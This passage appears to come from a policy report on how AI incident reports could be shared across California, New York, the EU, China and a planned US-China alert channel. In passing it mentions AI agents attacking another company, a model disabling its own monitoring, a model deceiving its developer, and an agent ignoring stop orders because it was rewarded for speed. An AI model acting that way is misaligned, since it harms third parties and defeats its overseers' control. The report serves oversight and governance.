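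California's first report could show whether developers filed anything in 2026, which only the state government and the companies know. A total of zero would also be informative, because OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control.

Adding up totals from several authorities doesn't give a world total, because the same incident may be reported to more than one of them. If California reported four incidents in a year, New York five and the European Commission 12, the number of separate incidents could be anywhere from 12, if the Commission's figure included all of the states' incidents, to 21, if none overlapped. An international body would need a date, a model name or some other detail that links the reports to tell which, and anonymisation tends to remove those details.

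Anonymising the reports will also be difficult because there are so few large developers. If California described a case in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, readers would immediately guess who was responsible. Cal OES might respond by describing incidents so vaguely that engineers elsewhere couldn't learn anything from them.

### Chinese limits on sending data abroad

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies and individuals in the country to get official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. Separate rules require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before a company sends "important data" abroad. An international AI body might not count as law enforcement, and an incident report might not contain important data, but a cautious Chinese developer would probably ask for permission anyway.

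These rules restrict companies much more than they restrict the Chinese government. The generative AI measures of 2023 require inspecting officials to protect state secrets, trade secrets and personal information, but Beijing decides what counts as a state secret and can share a report with another government. An international body would get only what Beijing chose to share, and couldn't easily get the rest from Chinese companies.

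### Which fields the laws would supply

The next table lists nine pieces of information that an international body would want about training runs and incidents. The EU column applies to developers that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Field | EU | California, New York and Illinois | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes, as the company filing | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Yes | No separate item | Yes, for filed public services | Probably |
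| Training compute | Yes, an estimate | No | No | Only that it exceeds 10^26 |
| Hardware location | No | No | No | No |
| Start and end dates of the run | No | No | No | No |
| Incident type | Yes | Yes | For cybersecurity incidents | No |
| Severity | Yes | No separate item | For cybersecurity incidents | No |
| Cause | Yes, by the final report | No | For cybersecurity incidents | No |
| Remedy | Yes | No | For cybersecurity incidents | No |

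The developer's identity is the only information that every regime collects. No regime routinely collects the location of the hardware or the dates of the training run. Biden's order would have given the US government the locations of large clusters, but nothing has replaced its reporting requirement.

China requires more information about incidents than its AI rules alone would suggest. Under its 2025 cybersecurity measures, the affected operator must report the type and level of the incident, the harm, a preliminary cause and the steps taken. But the report often comes from the victim of the incident rather than the AI developer.

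The state forms have no line for the model's name, which may be the most troublesome omission and the least justified. The Commission has an estimate of a model's training compute, and California may have a report that the same developer lost control of a model. If the report doesn't name the model, an international body can't be sure that both records concern the same one. Developers will often name the model in the description anyway, but the states could ensure this by adding one line to their forms.

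Hardware location and run dates are harder to add because a developer may spread one run across several sites, or pause it and restart it from a saved copy. The law would have to specify which of these events to report, and whether the developer or the cloud company that owns the chips should report them.

### Attempts at a common format

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in February 2025. It contains 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system involved. Governments can adopt the format while keeping their own rules about who must report.

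The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its list of harms closely resembles the EU's, so European reports should fit the OECD's format well. The hazard category could include near misses, which most of the mandatory regimes leave out.

California's short report on the Antwerp accident would fit the OECD framework less well, because officials would have to leave many fields blank where nobody had collected the information. The framework also covers only incidents and hazards, so it can't be used to register a training run in which nothing has gone wrong.

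The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency of the group. Under its reporting framework, companies fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the process's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. The topics include risk assessment, information security and incident management. The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025, and major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round.

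These answers describe a company's procedures rather than particular events. A developer could describe how it manages incidents completely and honestly without mentioning that its agents had attacked another company the month before. The questionnaire is more useful as evidence that developers in several countries will answer the same questions in public. Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither lets an international body obtain a report that a company or government does not want to share.

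### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same sentence but called them "AI incidents". The White House fact sheet nevertheless said that both leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also set up a wider dialogue on risks and benefits, which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"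 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

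Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention the incident channel. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement. By early December there was no public sign that either government had used the channel, and neither had published a threshold for doing so.

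The main weakness of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents may be domestic reporting in each country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

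Triolo's likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the trigger would have applied, but no federal law would have required OpenAI to tell the US government. California's law wouldn't have helped either, as Cal OES reads it. The US government would have depended on OpenAI volunteering the information, and the Chinese government might well have heard first from the victim under its own cybersecurity rules.

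The same could happen in reverse if a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American hospital. The developer might not have to tell the CAC, so American officials could be asking Chinese counterparts who had never heard of the incident. Having someone to ask would still be better than having nobody, particularly if the Americans suspected a deliberate attack.

Experts disagree on how serious an incident should be before one government alerts the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo's trigger would produce more alerts than Chan's because it doesn't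 depend on harm. A low threshold might be better at first, since staff who exchange one message every few years get little practice.

The channel also depends on the overall relationship between the two countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the détente. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. An alert channel needs less trust than most other agreements because each side can decide case by case what to share, but this also allows either side to share nothing.

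### Accepting another authority's report

A government can reduce duplicate filing by accepting a report a company has already filed elsewhere. The clauses in the California and New York laws that accept equivalent federal standards are a possible model. The law firm Davis Polk lists approving these standards among the tasks of New York's new office.

In California, Cal OES first adopts a regulation designating a federal law, rule or guidance document. This federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and can withdraw the declaration later. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

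New York's clause works the same way but covers only incident reports, so developers would still owe the state their internal-use summaries.

State legislators could extend these clauses to foreign standards, but the EU's Code of Practice would have trouble passing the present test. The Code requires much more information in its reports than California does, and all of its deadlines are 15 days or less. But California's law sometimes requires a report when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, and the Code doesn't clearly do so. Most of the Code's deadlines are also longer than New York's 72 hours. California's rules would fail a European version of the test by a wider margin, since they don't require developers to report a root cause and don't cover many of the deaths that the EU's rules do.

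Partial recognition would be more realistic. California could accept a copy of the European report for any incident that meets both definitions, and keep its own form for the rest. Developers wouldn't save much work, because the state's form takes only a few sentences. The state would gain more, because Cal OES would receive a root cause analysis it can't currently require.

New York also asks developers that use its clause for copies of their federal reports, which may be the most useful idea for an international body. Article 78 restricts what the Commission does with a report, and SB 53 restricts what Cal OES does with one, but neither stops a developer from sending its own report to someone else. A country could therefore require developers to send copies of their reports directly to an international body. This would avoid much of the difficulty over who may receive the reports, except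 in China, where a company might need approval to send the data.

### Proposals for a wider system

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country's regulation met agreed standards, leaving the oversight of individual companies to national regulators. Countries would enforce the standards by refusing imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The organisation would need to check that national authorities were collecting incident reports and acting on them, but it wouldn't need to see every report. California might have difficulty getting certified because its officials can't routinely verify what developers tell them.

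Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, so that inspectors can compare those records with the developer's account of the run. Governments would also track who owned the chips. These measures would supply the two fields that no current law collects, but they would require changes to hardware and more inspection than any major power has accepted. Ordinary notifications would be a much smaller step and would at least give inspectors a claim to check.

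The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a simpler model. It requires a country to promptly notify any other countries that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to give the accident's time, location and nature. An AI version could start with a similarly short message stating the date, developer, model and type of incident, and whether the danger continues. The EU's reports would contain nearly all of this, and the American states would have most of it if they asked for the model's name.

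A convention on AI incidents would depend more on domestic reporting than the nuclear convention does, because other countries can detect radiation from a serious accident when it crosses their borders. Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced anything. If an unreleased AI model disabled its own monitoring, people outside the company might never notice.

#### Trade secrets

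Developers object that reports could reveal how they train their models. A competitor can infer how much a company is spending on its next product from even a compute estimate, and a root cause analysis may describe valuable training methods. The risk grows if the report goes to a government that supports a rival company.

This is a good reason not to send full reports to every country, but a much weaker reason to share nothing. Other developers need to know that a reward for finishing quickly can lead an agent to ignore orders to stop, but they don't need the training code. Oxford Law Blogs makes a similar point about access for regulators, arguing that confidential but enforceable terms are better than a choice between publication and secrecy. For training runs, a body could publish yearly totals and keep individual estimates confidential until the developer releases the model.

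#### National security

Governments may be more reluctant than companies to have the reports shared internationally. A report about stolen weights could show a foreign intelligence service which defences failed. Complete records of training runs would reveal how fast a country's AI industry was growing, and the location of a large cluster could help an enemy choose targets in a war.

The concern about location is real but limited, because the largest data centres already appear in planning documents and satellite images. Details of security failures are more sensitive, and an authority could leave them out of the first alert. The nuclear convention lets countries decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could treat military models the same way. Some of the most dangerous incidents might then go unreported, but governments would be unlikely to sign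 an agreement without such an exception.

Triolo thought the US-China channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. A leak would do more damage in that channel than in an arrangement between allies, so the United States might reasonably send China a short warning and send the EU or Japan the technical details.

#### Less candid reporting

The hardest objection to answer is that sharing reports could make companies less candid. A company that reports an incident to California risks a relatively small penalty there. If Cal OES passed the report to the European Commission, the same company might face an EU investigation and a much larger fine. Its lawyers would know this when they wrote the report, and might leave out anything the state didn't strictly require, including almost all the useful information.

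Sharing reports more widely could leave the original authority less informed if it led developers to report less. Suppose developers discover 10 incidents in a year that they could plausibly argue fall outside the law, and report eight when the reports stay in California. If they would report only five once foreign regulators could read them, California would lose three reports and other governments would gain five. Whether this would be better overall depends on how much the other governments could do with those five reports.

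Governments could reduce the loss by agreeing that recipients may not use a shared report as evidence against the company that wrote it, much as Representative Moran's bill would protect reports to the US Commerce Department. A foreign regulator might resist, since the report could be its first sign that a company had broken its country's law, but it might never receive the report without the agreement.
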